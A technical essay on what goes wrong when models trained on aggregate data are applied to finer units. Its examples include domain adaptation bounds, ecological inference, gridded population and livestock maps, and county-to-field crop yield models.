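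The predictions of networks with many inputs may instead drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and others that found this drift on eight datasets. The constant was close to the best guess someone could make without looking at the inputs. A network that reads satellite images might therefore flatten out much as a forest does, while one with a few numerical inputs is more likely to continue along a line. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an extreme one. An analyst can find out which of these a particular model does, without any outcome data, by plotting its predictions for inputs from the target range.

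The table puts the three parts together for the two invented countries. "Flat" means that predictions stop changing at three training standard deviations.

| Soil and model | Noise floor | Added inside the range | Added outside the range | Total error on farms | R² on farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal soil, linear | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Equal soil, flat | 40 | 0 | 6 | 46 | 42% |
| Unequal soil, linear | 42 | 3 | 12 | 57 | 25% |
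| Unequal soil, flat | 42 | 3 | 18 | 63 | 18% |

With unequal soil and a linear model, a single wrong slope causes all 15 units of added error. Only 3 of them come from farms inside the training range, because a wrong slope adds most of its error far from the average. Good predictions for farms that resemble an average district are therefore weak evidence that the model works for other farms.

### A general bound on the error

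Researchers who study domain adaptation, the use of a model on a different kind of data from its training data, have a general inequality for the error after a move. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for models that give yes-or-no answers, where the error is the share of wrong answers. Applied to levels of aggregation, it reads

target-level error ≤ training-level error + D/2 + sampling allowance + λ

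- **Training-level error** is the model's share of wrong answers on units like those it was trained on.
- **D** measures how much the inputs differ between the levels, counting only differences that matter to this type of model. Take any two models of the type and find how often they disagree with each other at each level. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. An analyst can estimate it from inputs alone.
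- **The sampling allowance** covers the chance that the available inputs are unrepresentative. It equals 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of inputs from each level, d measures the flexibility of the model type, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
- **λ** is the smallest total error, adding the two levels together, that any single model of this type could achieve.

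The sampling allowance alone can make the bound too large to be a useful estimate of error. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each level, the allowance is 0.57, which is higher than the error rate of a coin toss. With a million inputs, it falls to 0.07. The bound is mainly useful for showing which parts of the problem we can assess from inputs alone.

λ reflects any change in the relation between inputs and answers. In an extreme case, the inputs are distributed identically at both levels, but the yes-or-no answer for a farm is always the opposite of the answer for a district with the same inputs. A model that is perfect on districts has a training-level error of 0, and D is also 0. But any model that is right about a given input at one level is wrong about it at the other, so λ is 1. The bound on the model's farm-level error is therefore 1, which is also its actual error, because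 it is wrong about every farm.

Computing λ requires target labels, meaning measured outcomes for target units, because part of λ is an error rate on those units. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives a later version of the bound that replaces λ with the error from applying one domain's true rule in the other. Computing that error still requires knowing the target's true rule.

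Ben-David and colleagues expected the rules to differ little in practice. This is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one group of email users to another, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is riskier to assume this when the level of aggregation changes, because aggregation can itself change the relation.

### Why reweighting has nothing to work with

A standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by the density of its input at the target level divided by the density at the training level. If a certain dose is twice as common among farms as among district averages, districts with that average dose count double.

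Reweighting fails where the training level has no examples to reweight. In the farm example, a district three standard deviations from the average would count 55 times as much as an average one, so a few extreme districts would dominate the fit. The 32% of farms that lie further out would have almost no districts to represent them. More districts would help only slowly, because the inputs have nine times as much variance at the target level as at the training level, and for normally distributed inputs the variance of the weights is infinite whenever that ratio exceeds two.

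Reweighting does not correct for a changed relation either. In the country with poor soils, the district averages follow a line with a slope of 0.62 throughout their range, so any weighting of the districts gives the same slope. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for reweighted models under the assumption that the relation is the same in both domains. The guarantee weakens as the input distributions move apart.

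### What aggregate data alone can establish

Aggregate data limit what can be true of individuals. *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation*, a 1953 paper by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis, showed how to calculate the limits. Suppose 40% of the people in a district have trait X and 30% have outcome Y. The rate of Y among people with X is highest, at 30/40 or 75%, if everyone with Y also has X. It is lowest, at 0%, if everyone with Y lacks X, which is possible because 60% of people lack X. By the same reasoning, the rate among people without X may be anything from 0 to 50%.

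The two rates must satisfy 0.4 × (rate with X) + 0.6 × (rate without X) = 0.3. For example, if the rate with X is 75%, the rate without X is 0. Infinitely many other pairs also satisfy the equation.

Nearly uniform districts are much more informative. If 95% of people have X and 30% have Y, people without X can account for at most 5 of the 30 percentage points, so the rate of Y among people with X is between 26% and 32%. If this district and the previous one have equal populations, the rate among people with X across both is between 19% and 44%. An analyst can calculate these limits from published totals in a few minutes, without any assumptions about behaviour.

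To get a single estimate instead of a range, the analyst has to add assumptions. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, set out what is required for ecological inference, the estimation of individual-level relations from group data. Their main assumption, coarsening at random, is that among areas alike on measured characteristics such as density and education, the average outcome for each kind of person does not depend on the area's size or on how many people of each kind live there. In the farm example, the slope between districts would have to equal the slope within them among districts with equally good soil.

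The assumption is rarely believable when there are no measured characteristics to adjust for. In McCartan and Kuriwaki's air pollution example, the assumption would imply that low-income residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average.

The method also needs enough variation in composition among otherwise similar areas. It fits a regression to the area averages, with effects that can vary with the measured characteristics. It then predicts the outcome for an imaginary area made up entirely of one group, averages these predictions over the places where the group lives, and corrects the result for errors in the regression. Few ZIP-code areas in the United States consist of a single race and income group, so the pollution estimates rely on the kind of extrapolation discussed above.

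McCartan and Kuriwaki tested the method in the Miami area, where voter records include both race and party. They estimated what share of each racial group's party registrants were Republican, using only totals for 1,759 precincts, and compared the estimates with the true values. A plain regression gave estimates that were 9 percentage points too high for both White and Hispanic voters, and negative shares for Black and Asian voters. After they adjusted for 16 characteristics and for location, the errors were 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters improved by more than ten points but remained imprecise.

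Part of the trouble was that Hispanic voters' party registration differs from place to place. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republican, compared with 24% elsewhere. An analyst who did not know to include Cuban origin would have had a worse model and no clear sign that it was worse.

The estimates for single precincts were less accurate, with typical errors of 7.3 points for White voters, 9.7 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters. The 95% intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time for every group. This is encouraging for local estimation, but it comes from one metropolitan area with unusually rich data.

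Aggregate data allow only a weak test of coarsening at random, so McCartan and Kuriwaki recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result. In the pollution data, they estimated a racial gap in exposure among people earning less than $20,000. An unmeasured factor as influential as education or poverty would probably not reverse that gap, but one as influential as geographic location easily could.

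Partial identification avoids such assumptions, or adds them one at a time, and reports the full range of answers consistent with the data. Moon's *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) extends Duncan and Davis's bounds to several traits at once. Published tables usually give the share of each trait separately, such as the shares of students who are White and who are poor, but not the share who are both. Moon's method searches all combinations of traits and outcomes consistent with the published figures for those that make the quantity of interest smallest and largest.

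Moon applied it to school tests in Rhode Island in 2019, using totals for four counties. The aim was to estimate the difference in mathematics pass rates between White and non-White students who were neither economically disadvantaged nor still learning English. The data allowed any value from −0.974 to 0.897, out of a possible range of −1 to 1. Assuming that disadvantaged students pass less often than others with the same characteristics narrowed the range only slightly, to between −0.909 and 0.897. Moon had merged school districts into counties to keep the search manageable, and the original districts might have given narrower ranges.

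Moon's draft also argues that aggregate data can never rule out a difference of zero without further assumptions. This is true within a single county, where every kind of student might pass at the county's average rate, but not across counties. If one county had only White students and a pass rate of 90%, and another had no White students and a pass rate of 10%, the difference would be exactly 80 points. The version published in December 2025 reports that pass rates in the Rhode Island data vary across student groups and counties.

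Aggregate data can also refute an assumption. Moon assumed that students with the same characteristics had the same pass rate in every county, and found that no combination of characteristics and outcomes fitted the published figures. A modeller can run the same check before moving a model to another level of aggregation. If no single individual-level relation could have produced the averages of all the training units, a model that applies one relation everywhere is wrong for at least some of those units.

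## Census models applied to grid cells: why the training-level score misleads

Many population maps, including the maps of Kenya, Vietnam and Cambodia described earlier, come from random forests trained on census units and applied to grid cells. So do the best-known livestock maps, which epidemiologists use to study diseases such as avian influenza. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published the first global set, Gridded Livestock of the World, in 2007. According to FAO's *Global distributions*, the series is in its fourth version, and the dataset FAO released in 2024 matches national figures for 2020.

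These maps are a good example of what changing the level of aggregation does in practice, because researchers have occasionally had counts fine enough to check them.

### From unit totals to cells

In the standard procedure, which Stevens and colleagues used, a random forest trained on census units predicts the logarithm of each cell's population density. The modeller then converts these predictions back to densities and divides each unit's official count among its cells in proportion to them.

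Logarithms help because densities are extremely uneven. Nepal's wards, its smallest census units, have an average density of 9 people per hectare, a median of 2.8 and a maximum of 1,476. Uninhabited units drop out of the training data because zero has no logarithm.

Livestock maps add a first step, which is to exclude unsuitable land before calculating the density used for training. *Mapping the Global Distribution of Livestock* (Robinson, Wint and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a district of 100 square kilometres with 100 cattle. If half the land is unsuitable, the training density is two animals per square kilometre instead of one, and the unsuitable cells get none.

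The last step, rescaling, uses this formula:

people in a cell = unit's count × cell's weight / sum of the weights in the unit

Suppose a unit has 600 people in three cells of one hectare each. The table shows how rescaling changes the predictions of two invented models. The first predicts half the true density everywhere. The second ranks the cells correctly, but its predictions are too close together.

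| Cell | True count | First model | First model, rescaled | Second model | Second model, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower blocks | 480 | 240 | 480 | 80 | 300 |
| Terraced houses | 90 | 45 | 90 | 60 | 225 |
| Edge of town | 30 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 600 | 160 | 600 |

Rescaling corrects the first model completely, because it removes any error that multiplies every cell in a unit by the same factor. A forest can introduce such an error because it averages the logarithms of its training densities. For densities of 1 and 100, this gives 10 when converted back, instead of the ordinary average of 50.5. Rescaling removes this shortfall if it is proportionally the same in every cell of the unit.

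Rescaling does not correct the second model's error, because it does not change the ratios between cells. The tower blocks have 16 times as many people as the edge of town, but the model gives them four times as many, both before and after rescaling. The 180 people missing from the tower blocks end up in the other two cells. Rescaling can raise a cell's density above the highest in the training data, but only by multiplying its neighbours' densities by the same factor.

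The forest learns from differences between units, and its usual error estimate measures how well it predicts such differences. But the finished map takes those differences from the census. It uses the forest only to distribute people within each unit, which the error estimate does not measure and the training data do not show. In the terms of the farm example, the forest learns the between-group relation, b, but the map depends on the within-group relation, w.

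Adding up the finished map's cells doesn't test the model either, because the cells in each unit sum to its official count however badly the model distributes people within it.

### Thai poultry: better scores, worse maps

Thailand counted its poultry village by village in 2010. Da Re, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) used that census in *Downscaling livestock census data using multivariate predictive models* to train the same kind of model on coarse and fine versions of the data and compare each model's predictions with the village counts.

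The study mapped chickens and ducks separately, using 53,301 village records. It totalled the birds by district, sub-district and village, which average about 23.6, 8.3 and 3.1 kilometres across. (The article's main text gives 557, 70 and 8 kilometres, but these are really areas in square kilometres.) No file of village boundaries existed, so the study assigned each piece of land to the nearest village. For districts and sub-districts, it also used square units of the same average size to separate the effect of size from the effect of shape.

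For each version, a random forest was trained on 70% of the units and used to predict densities for 500-metre cells. The first test aggregated these predictions to the level of the training units and compared them with the data for the other 30%. This was repeated with 20 random splits. A second test compared the predictions with the village data, regardless of which units the forest had been trained on.

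| Change in the training data | Score on held-out units of the training size | Correlation with village data |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser units | Higher correlation, smaller error | Lower |
| Squares instead of real boundaries | Higher correlation, similar or larger error | About the same |
| Inputs from one random point per unit instead of the unit's average | Slightly smaller error | Slightly higher |

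A modeller who chose training units by the training-level score would have picked districts, the worst of the three for predicting villages. That score improves with coarser units because averaging makes districts easier to predict than villages, an effect Gehlke and Biehl observed in 1934. District and village errors measure accuracy at different levels, so comparing them does not show which forest makes the better map.

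Robinson, Wint and colleagues describe an earlier test on ducks in Thailand that supports the same conclusion. Predictions for third-level administrative units were fairly good when the training data came from first-level units, and worse when only the national total was available.

Da Re and colleagues sensibly conclude that modellers should train on the finest units available, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the change of level. A country has far fewer districts than villages, so the district forests had far fewer training examples. The village forests may also have had the advantage of being tested on villages they were trained on, as they don't report whether the second test left those out. Such an overlap wouldn't explain why the sub-district forests did better than the district forests.

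The differences in the second test were also fairly small. The predictions clustered more tightly around the average than the observed densities did, but correlation doesn't measure this, because it stays the same if every prediction moves halfway towards the average.

Ducks were easier to map than chickens. Thai farmers raise chickens almost everywhere, but keep ducks mainly in wetlands where rice grows twice a year. Da Re and colleagues suggest that aggregation affected the duck data less because ducks are clustered. This fits the earlier algebra, in which averaging removes less variation when neighbouring places are alike.

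### Nepal: widening the range of the training data

Cells have a wider range of densities than the units that contain them, so a random forest trained on units lacks examples of the most crowded and emptiest places. Sinha, Gaughan and colleagues (2019) examined this mismatch in *Assessing the spatial sensitivity of a random forest model* by varying the range of the training data while keeping the number of training units fixed.

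Of Nepal's 36,042 wards, 35,989 had inhabitants and could be used. Some belong to clusters of adjoining crowded wards or adjoining sparse ones. The crowded clusters are mostly in the Kathmandu valley and other large cities, and many of the sparse ones are in the northern mountains. A sample with many clustered wards therefore contains more extreme densities.

Sinha and colleagues drew samples of about 10,080 wards, raising the share of clustered wards from 5% to 90% in 18 steps, with 100 samples at each step. For each sample they calculated Moran's I, which measures how closely wards resemble their neighbours. It is near 0 when there is no resemblance and near 1 when the resemblance is strong. It was 0.65 for the whole country and ranged from 0.37 to 0.87 across the samples. For comparison, they drew another 200 samples, half purely random and half spread evenly over the map.

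There were no counts for cells, so they checked the results at ward level. They divided the totals of Nepal's 3,647 local authorities, which contain about ten wards each, among 100-metre cells, then added up the cells in each ward and compared the sum with the ward's census count.

| Wards used for training | Range of cell predictions (log scale) | Average error per ward | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
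| Few clustered wards (Moran's I 0.45) | 4.1 | 295 people | 94% |
| Typical mix (0.65) | 5.5 | 291 people | 89% |
| Many clustered wards (0.85) | 6.1 | 298 people | 89% |
| All wards | | 285 people | 85% |

(The relative error is a root mean square, so large misses count for more in it than in the average error.)

More extreme training data widened the range of the predictions. The scale uses natural logarithms, so a difference of 2 is a factor of about seven. But the errors in the ward counts hardly changed, and the sample with the widest range had the largest average error. That sample also had the best R² on wards left out of individual trees. A sample full of extremes has more variance to explain, so its high R² partly reflects the choice of wards.

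An average error of 285 people is large, because the average ward has only about 730. The error is probably even worse for a map of cells. The forests were trained on wards, and the most accurate one was trained on the same wards used to check it. The test therefore leaves out the step from wards to 100-metre cells, where the missing extremes matter most. Sinha and colleagues expect the forest to underestimate the densest places at that scale, and they say they cannot generalise about how well it does without cell counts.

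### A simulated city in Namibia

Few censuses in poorer countries record each household's coordinates, and those that do rarely release them. For *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* (2022), Thomson, Leasure and colleagues therefore simulated a population whose exact location they knew.

They chose Khomas, the Namibian region that contains the capital, Windhoek. They marked its buildings by hand on satellite images and placed 97,667 artificial households in them, using census and survey data to decide which kind of household belonged where. Of these households, 35,001 were in slums. The inputs to the population model, such as roads and night-time lights, were real data, including their flaws.

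They produced 32 imitation censuses from this population. The data were 0, 5, 10 or 15 years old and either complete or undercounted at one of three levels, the worst of which missed 60% of slum households and 10% of the rest. (In published studies of real censuses, the average undercount in slums was 46%.) Each census gave counts either for 922 enumeration areas, the patches that census-takers work through, or for ten constituencies. Thomson and colleagues applied WorldPop's method to each census and compared the resulting estimates for 100-metre cells with the households they had placed there.

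Errors in the cells were surprisingly similar whether the census was current and complete or 15 years old with most slum households missing. Most of the error was present even with perfect counts, so it must have come from the model, its inputs and the aggregation.

With perfect counts, the model underestimated the population of the average 300-metre slum cell by 353 people when trained on enumeration areas and by 498 when trained on constituencies. Elsewhere in the city, it underestimated by 187 and 165 people per cell, respectively. In rural cells, it overestimated slightly, by 14 and 3.

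The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Rescaling preserves the total, so an undercount in some cells must be matched by an overcount in others. Yet for cells of 600 metres and more, the article reports average undercounts in slums, in the rest of the city and in the countryside. It leaves out cells with an estimate below one person, but these hold too few people to account for the difference. It also reports an average error of zero for 100-metre slum cells when the model used enumeration areas, which is hard to reconcile with 353 people missing from a block of nine such cells.

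Field counts also suggest that these maps show too few people. Thomson and colleagues cite a comparison of nine population maps with counts from slums in Kenya and Nigeria. The WorldPop map of the same type accounted for 11% of the residents, and the best of the nine accounted for 34%. Vaccination campaigns use such maps, and if a map shows half the true number of children in a neighbourhood, a campaign that has reached half of them will appear to have reached them all.

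Thomson and colleagues consider three explanations. One is specific to this version of WorldPop's method, which assigns a fraction of a person to every cell on land and so places people in millions of empty cells. This effect was minor, because nearly all the misplaced people were within 200 to 300 metres of a settlement. Coarse inputs mattered more. The night-time lights had a resolution of about 900 metres and the land cover about 300 metres, which blurred the edges of settlements. Roads are mapped precisely, but they are more useful for locating a town than for identifying its crowded blocks.

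They think the most important explanation is that densities are averaged. An enumeration area may include a packed slum, a road and a stretch of open ground, but the random forest is trained only on their average density. With no example of a density as high as the slum's, it predicts too few people there, and rescaling assigns the missing residents to less crowded cells in the same area.

If averaging were the whole story, finer census units should have helped a great deal. They reduced the typical error only slightly. They also increased the share of people placed in cells where nobody lived:

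| Cell size | In empty cells, using 922 enumeration areas | In empty cells, using ten constituencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| 300 metres | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Thomson and colleagues do not explain the increase. The weak effect of finer units is even more striking because the constituency forest had only ten training examples, which should have been a severe handicap. They think enumeration areas are still too coarse and that the training data should include some places close to the size of a cell, for example from household surveys or counts made by slum residents' organisations. The results are equally consistent with inputs that do not distinguish crowded blocks from quiet ones, in which case finer counts alone would help little. Thomson and colleagues also recommend data on building outlines.

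The Thai and Namibian results are compatible, since finer training units gave better predictions at the fine level in both. In the Namibian simulation, even the better predictions could be far from accurate enough for a single neighbourhood, but the simulation covers only one region and one version of one method.

### How the current maps handle the mismatch

WorldPop has since adopted part of this advice. Its *Global Demographic Data* (2025) describes new maps of 242 countries and territories for each year from 2015 to 2030. The method is much the same as before, but it now assigns people only to cells with buildings or other signs of settlement. WorldPop identifies these cells from satellite data and from building outlines published by Google and Microsoft.

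This largely solves the problem of empty cells, as long as the settlement data are right. If the data omit a hamlet, the map assigns its residents to neighbouring settlements, as *Top-Down Population Modelling* points out. Restricting the map to settled cells also doesn't help the random forest estimate how crowded each cell is. WorldPop says that its new maps may fail to capture high urban densities in some countries. To follow trends over time, it needed two censuses with matching boundaries, and in some places these were available only for coarser units than it had used before.

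The random forest's error estimate still comes from census units left out of individual trees' training data. WorldPop says it cannot check every grid square and asks users to report mistakes.

Livestock maps vary more in how they treat the problem. *Gridded Livestock of the World (GLW3)* describes two forms of FAO's third version, one that distributes each unit's animals according to a model and one that spreads them evenly. If an analysis reaches different conclusions with the two forms, the result depends on where the model places animals within units. *Annual global grided livestock mapping from 1961 to 2021* (2025) provides an uncertainty score for each 5-kilometre cell. Part of the score reflects how closely the cell's environment resembles the training data, so it can help identify unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in the relation between the inputs and livestock numbers.

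Two livestock maps from 2026 give more detail about their checks. The table compares them with WorldPop's.

| Map | Units used for training | Cell size | Totals that the cells match | Units used for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | Census units, varying by country | 100 metres | Each census unit | Census units |
| Parente and colleagues | Census units averaging 2,907 km² | 1 kilometre | Each country | Held-out census units |
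| Dufleit and colleagues | 32 municipalities | 225 metres | The whole archipelago | Municipalities |

In *Global distribution of cattle, horses, goats, sheep and buffaloes*, Parente, Ehrmann and colleagues (2026) mapped these animals for each year from 2000 to 2022, using 55,336 census units in 147 countries. On average, a unit covers as much land as 2,900 grid cells. They tested their random forests on units from separate blocks of land, about 200 kilometres wide, so that test units would rarely have close neighbours in the training data. Agreement with the census ranged from 0.55 for horses to 0.69 for buffaloes, where 1 is perfect. The models underestimated high densities and overestimated low ones.

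This test is more demanding than most such maps receive, but it still uses census units. Parente and colleagues note that their models are nonlinear, so predictions for cells may differ considerably from what the unit averages would suggest. They therefore rescale the cells to national totals. A single factor for a whole country cannot correct both a district that is too high and another that is too low, but WorldPop's unit-by-unit rescaling would.

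They removed the densest 2% of records as likely errors, which probably adds to the underestimation. For cattle, the cutoff was 1,511 animals per square kilometre. Removing these records also lowers the highest density the forest can predict for a cell. Some of the removed records may have been real, since feedlots can exceed that cattle density. The test data exclude the same records, so the published scores do not measure how well the model predicts such places.

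The map's 95% prediction intervals contained the true density for only 30% to 45% of the test units, so they are much too narrow even at the training level. They could be worse for single cells, where noise that averages out over 2,900 square kilometres remains. Parente and colleagues recommend caution with the intervals and suggest that anyone working within a country rescale the map to local census figures.

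Dufleit, Guerrini and colleagues (2026), in *Downscaling local distribution of cattle over Guadeloupe archipelago*, show that a model can score well and still predict implausible values for individual cells. They trained forests on the cattle densities of Guadeloupe's 32 municipalities and predicted densities for 225-metre cells. When they summed the predictions by municipality, the correlation between predicted and recorded counts was above 0.9. They do not mention holding out any municipalities, so this correlation probably measures how well the forests reproduce their training data.

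The highest municipal density was 0.65 cattle per hectare. Some cells should be far denser, because a municipality's average includes fields without cattle. But the highest prediction for a cell was 0.58 per hectare, or about three animals in a five-hectare cell. Dufleit and colleagues note that 20 or more cattle can occupy a smaller area, and suggest reading the predictions as averages over time.

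The census is also a problem because it records cattle where their owners live, which originally put the highest densities in the towns. Dufleit and colleagues moved the urban cattle to neighbouring municipalities in proportion to the length of the shared border, but this ignores obstacles such as steep valleys. Checking the grid-cell estimates would require records of where the animals are. The researchers propose collecting these by asking breeders how many cattle they keep on each plot.

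## County crop models applied to fields: measuring the loss against the right yardstick

Crop yields are easier to check at a fine level than populations or livestock, because many combine harvesters record the yield as they cross a field. Most of these records are private, so researchers often train yield models on published county averages and apply them to fields.

When a county model is applied to fields, the drop in R² overstates the loss caused by the transfer, because fields are harder for any model to predict. The right baseline is therefore a model trained at the target level, in this case one trained and tested on fields.

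### An experiment with 180,000 field records

*Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for corn, soybean and winter wheat in the United States. The county data were official average yields for 2017 to 2024, with 3,020 to 6,325 records per crop. The field data were 183,831 harvest records from Corteva, an agricultural company. The corn and soybean field records covered only 2017 and 2018, and the wheat records covered 2017 to 2022.

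They tried two sets of inputs. The first was monthly rainfall and warmth, plus Landsat satellite measurements of how the light reflected by the crop changed over the season. The second was embeddings from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that condenses a year of satellite, climate and terrain data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square. They averaged both sets over the pixels of the relevant crop in each county or field.

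They trained random forests and boosted trees. Boosted trees add decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives R² for the boosted trees and one random forest.

| Crop and inputs | County model on counties | County model on fields | Field model on fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, satellite and weather | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Corn, embeddings | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
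| Soybean, satellite and weather | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Soybean, embeddings | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Wheat, satellite and weather | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Wheat, embeddings | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Wheat, embeddings, random forest | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.43 |

Ma and colleagues tested the field models by holding out all the fields from a given county and year together, and the county models by holding out all the counties from a given state and year.

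### How much of the fall the transfer causes

With satellite and weather inputs, the county-trained corn model's R² fell by 0.42, from 0.80 on counties to 0.38 on fields. A model trained on fields reached only 0.46, so about four-fifths of the fall was not due to the transfer. The transfer accounts for the remaining 0.08, which makes the county-trained model's squared error on fields about 15% higher than the field-trained model's.

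Ma and colleagues attribute the general difficulty of predicting field yields to noisier yield records, fewer usable satellite observations and weather data too coarse to distinguish neighboring fields. Only the noisier yield records belong to the noise floor. Better inputs could reduce the other two problems, so a model could do better than the 0.46 this field model achieved.

Other studies found a similar gap when they scored a single set of predictions at several levels. *A million kernels of truth* (Deines, Patel and colleagues, 2021) compared satellite-based estimates of US maize yields with more than a million field observations. The squared correlation was 0.40 for 30-metre pixels, 0.45 for fields and 0.69 for counties.

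The gap between field and pixel accuracy varies too much for a standard correction. Miranda, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *YieldSAT*, trained models on 10-metre pixels and scored them on pixels and field averages. Their best model for Argentine soybean had an R² of 0.84 on fields and 0.73 on pixels. For Uruguayan soybean, the figures were 0.81 and 0.43. Miranda and colleagues think differences in the quality of the harvest records are a likely reason why results vary so much between countries and crops.

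The transfer worsened predictions far more for winter wheat with embeddings. The random forest scored 0.43 on fields when trained on fields, but −0.18 when trained on counties, which is worse than a constant prediction. The transfer roughly doubled the squared error and accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from the county score of 0.76.

For wheat, the embeddings did better at the county level than the satellite and weather inputs, so a modeller who chose inputs by county score would have picked the ones that failed on fields. Testing field models would not have revealed the problem either, because the two sets of inputs did about equally well there.

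A model could rank every field correctly and still have a negative R² if all its predictions were several tonnes too high, because Ma and colleagues' version of R² penalises constant errors. A few field measurements are enough to correct a constant error, but a model that cannot rank fields is of little use to a farmer. The published scores do not show which of these problems a model has.

### Why averaged embeddings did worse

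Ma and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is the compression in the embeddings, though they did not test this separately. Any one of the 64 numbers may represent different things in different parts of a county, so averaging it over the county could blur the information that matters for a single field. Measurements of reflected light, by contrast, keep their physical meaning at any scale.

Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *From Pixels to Patches*. They used embeddings to classify the land cover of 64-by-64-pixel patches. With AlphaEarth's embeddings, a linear classifier that used only the average of each patch was right 84.0% of the time in regions absent from its training data. Adding the minimum, maximum and standard deviation raised this to 90.6%. When the training and test patches came from the same regions, the gain was less than one percentage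 point.

So averaging discards useful information, at least for land cover. But the patches were the same size in training and testing, and the richer summaries might add to the error when a model is applied at a different level. A county contains far more pixels than a field, so its minimum and maximum will usually be more extreme.

The geometry of the embeddings also gives a reason to expect trouble. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) notes that AlphaEarth's embeddings are vectors of length one. The average of several different vectors of length one is always shorter than one. Its squared length is one minus the sum of the variances of their 64 components.

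If this variance were 0.05 within a typical field and 0.30 within a typical county, the average vector would have a length of 0.97 for the field and 0.84 for the county. A model trained on counties would then receive longer vectors than it had seen in training, even if the fields were ordinary. Ma and colleagues do not examine this. Rescaling every average to length one and repeating the experiment would show whether the difference in length matters.

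Averaging can also change physical measurements. If fields in a county turn green on different dates, the county's average greenness has a lower and broader peak than a typical field's. Several of the satellite inputs describe this peak, so their values differ between the county and field levels. The modest loss for corn suggests that this difference was tolerable for that crop.

The embeddings may be sensitive to unfamiliar inputs of any kind. Ma and colleagues also trained corn models on counties in the eastern Corn Belt and tested them on counties further west. The random forest scored 0.66 with satellite and weather inputs and 0.02 with embeddings. The training and test data were both county averages, so a change in the level of aggregation cannot explain the failure.

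### What the county data already contained

The field model's score of 0.46 for corn is one possible yardstick. Another is its R² of 0.33 when Ma and colleagues tested it on a year it had not seen, which is lower than the county model's 0.38. Taken at face value, this second comparison means that training on counties works better than training on fields.

The comparison is probably unfair to the field model. The corn fields cover only two years, so testing the field model on an unseen year means training it on just the other one. The county data run from 2017 to 2024, which includes both years, and Ma and colleagues do not mention removing the test years or places. The county model therefore seems to have learned from average yields for the same counties and years as the test fields.

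Testing a model on an unseen year can easily lower its score by more than the 0.05 difference between the two scores. In Miranda and colleagues' data on Argentine soybean fields, one neural network's R² fell from 0.72 to 0.50 when they held out whole years.

The possible overlap also affects the main comparison, because holding out a county and year together removes that county's test-year yields from the field model's training data, while the county model may have been trained on them. The true loss from the transfer for corn could therefore be more than 0.08. Checking this would require training the county model without the test year and comparing its result with the field model's 0.33.

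The overlap is acceptable when mapping past harvests, because the government has already published the county averages for those years. No such averages exist yet for next year's harvest, so the transfer scores in the table may be too optimistic for forecasting.

Another easy comparison is missing. A modeller could use each county's published average yield for a given year as the prediction for every field in that county. The published errors and R² values imply that the variance of corn yields among counties was about two-thirds of the variance among fields. This ratio is rough, because the county figures cover six more years and may not represent the same farms. But if county averages explain close to two-thirds of the variation in the field records, they would predict field yields better than every model in the table.

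The fields come from a dozen states, so a model can get a respectable R² by separating productive regions from poor ones, but a farmer already knows which region the farm is in. As with the population maps, the useful test is whether the model can distinguish units within the same county, and a single R² for all fields does not measure that.

Some researchers report a transferred model's score as a share of the score of a model trained on target data. *New AI Method Advances Prediction of Brazil's National Soybean Yield*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes predicting yields for Brazilian municipalities without training on any municipal yields. It reports that adapting a US model raised performance from 50% to 78% of a "theoretical upper limit", the best result from models trained on detailed local data.

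By the same measure, the US corn model with satellite and weather inputs reaches 83% of the score of a field-trained model, and the wheat model reaches 54%. But the corn model reaches 115% when the field-trained model is tested on an unseen year. The field-trained score is therefore a useful reference point but not a limit, and the ratio means little unless both models had access to the same years and places.

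### A single farm in Czechia

In *Making optimal use of limited field-scale data for crop yield forecasting*, Bueechi, Reuß and colleagues (2025) tested county-style models on a single Czech farm. They trained small neural networks on radar and optical satellite data and average yields for 160 administrative areas in Austria and Czechia. The farm's 914 fields lie within an area of 20 by 25 kilometres, so knowing the region could not help the models.

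One month before harvest, the regional model's R² on the farm's maize and wheat was below 0.14. Models trained on the farm's own fields scored between about 0.4 and 0.64, depending on the crop, so here the transfer caused most of the loss. For spring barley, the regional model came close to the field-trained one. (R² in this study is the squared correlation, which ignores constant errors. Ma and colleagues' version would probably have given lower figures.)

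Bueechi and colleagues blame the varied terrain, since the regional data mix mountain farms with lowland ones. The small test area probably contributed too. Apart from differences between years, almost all the variation on one farm is within-unit variation, which regional averages do not show.

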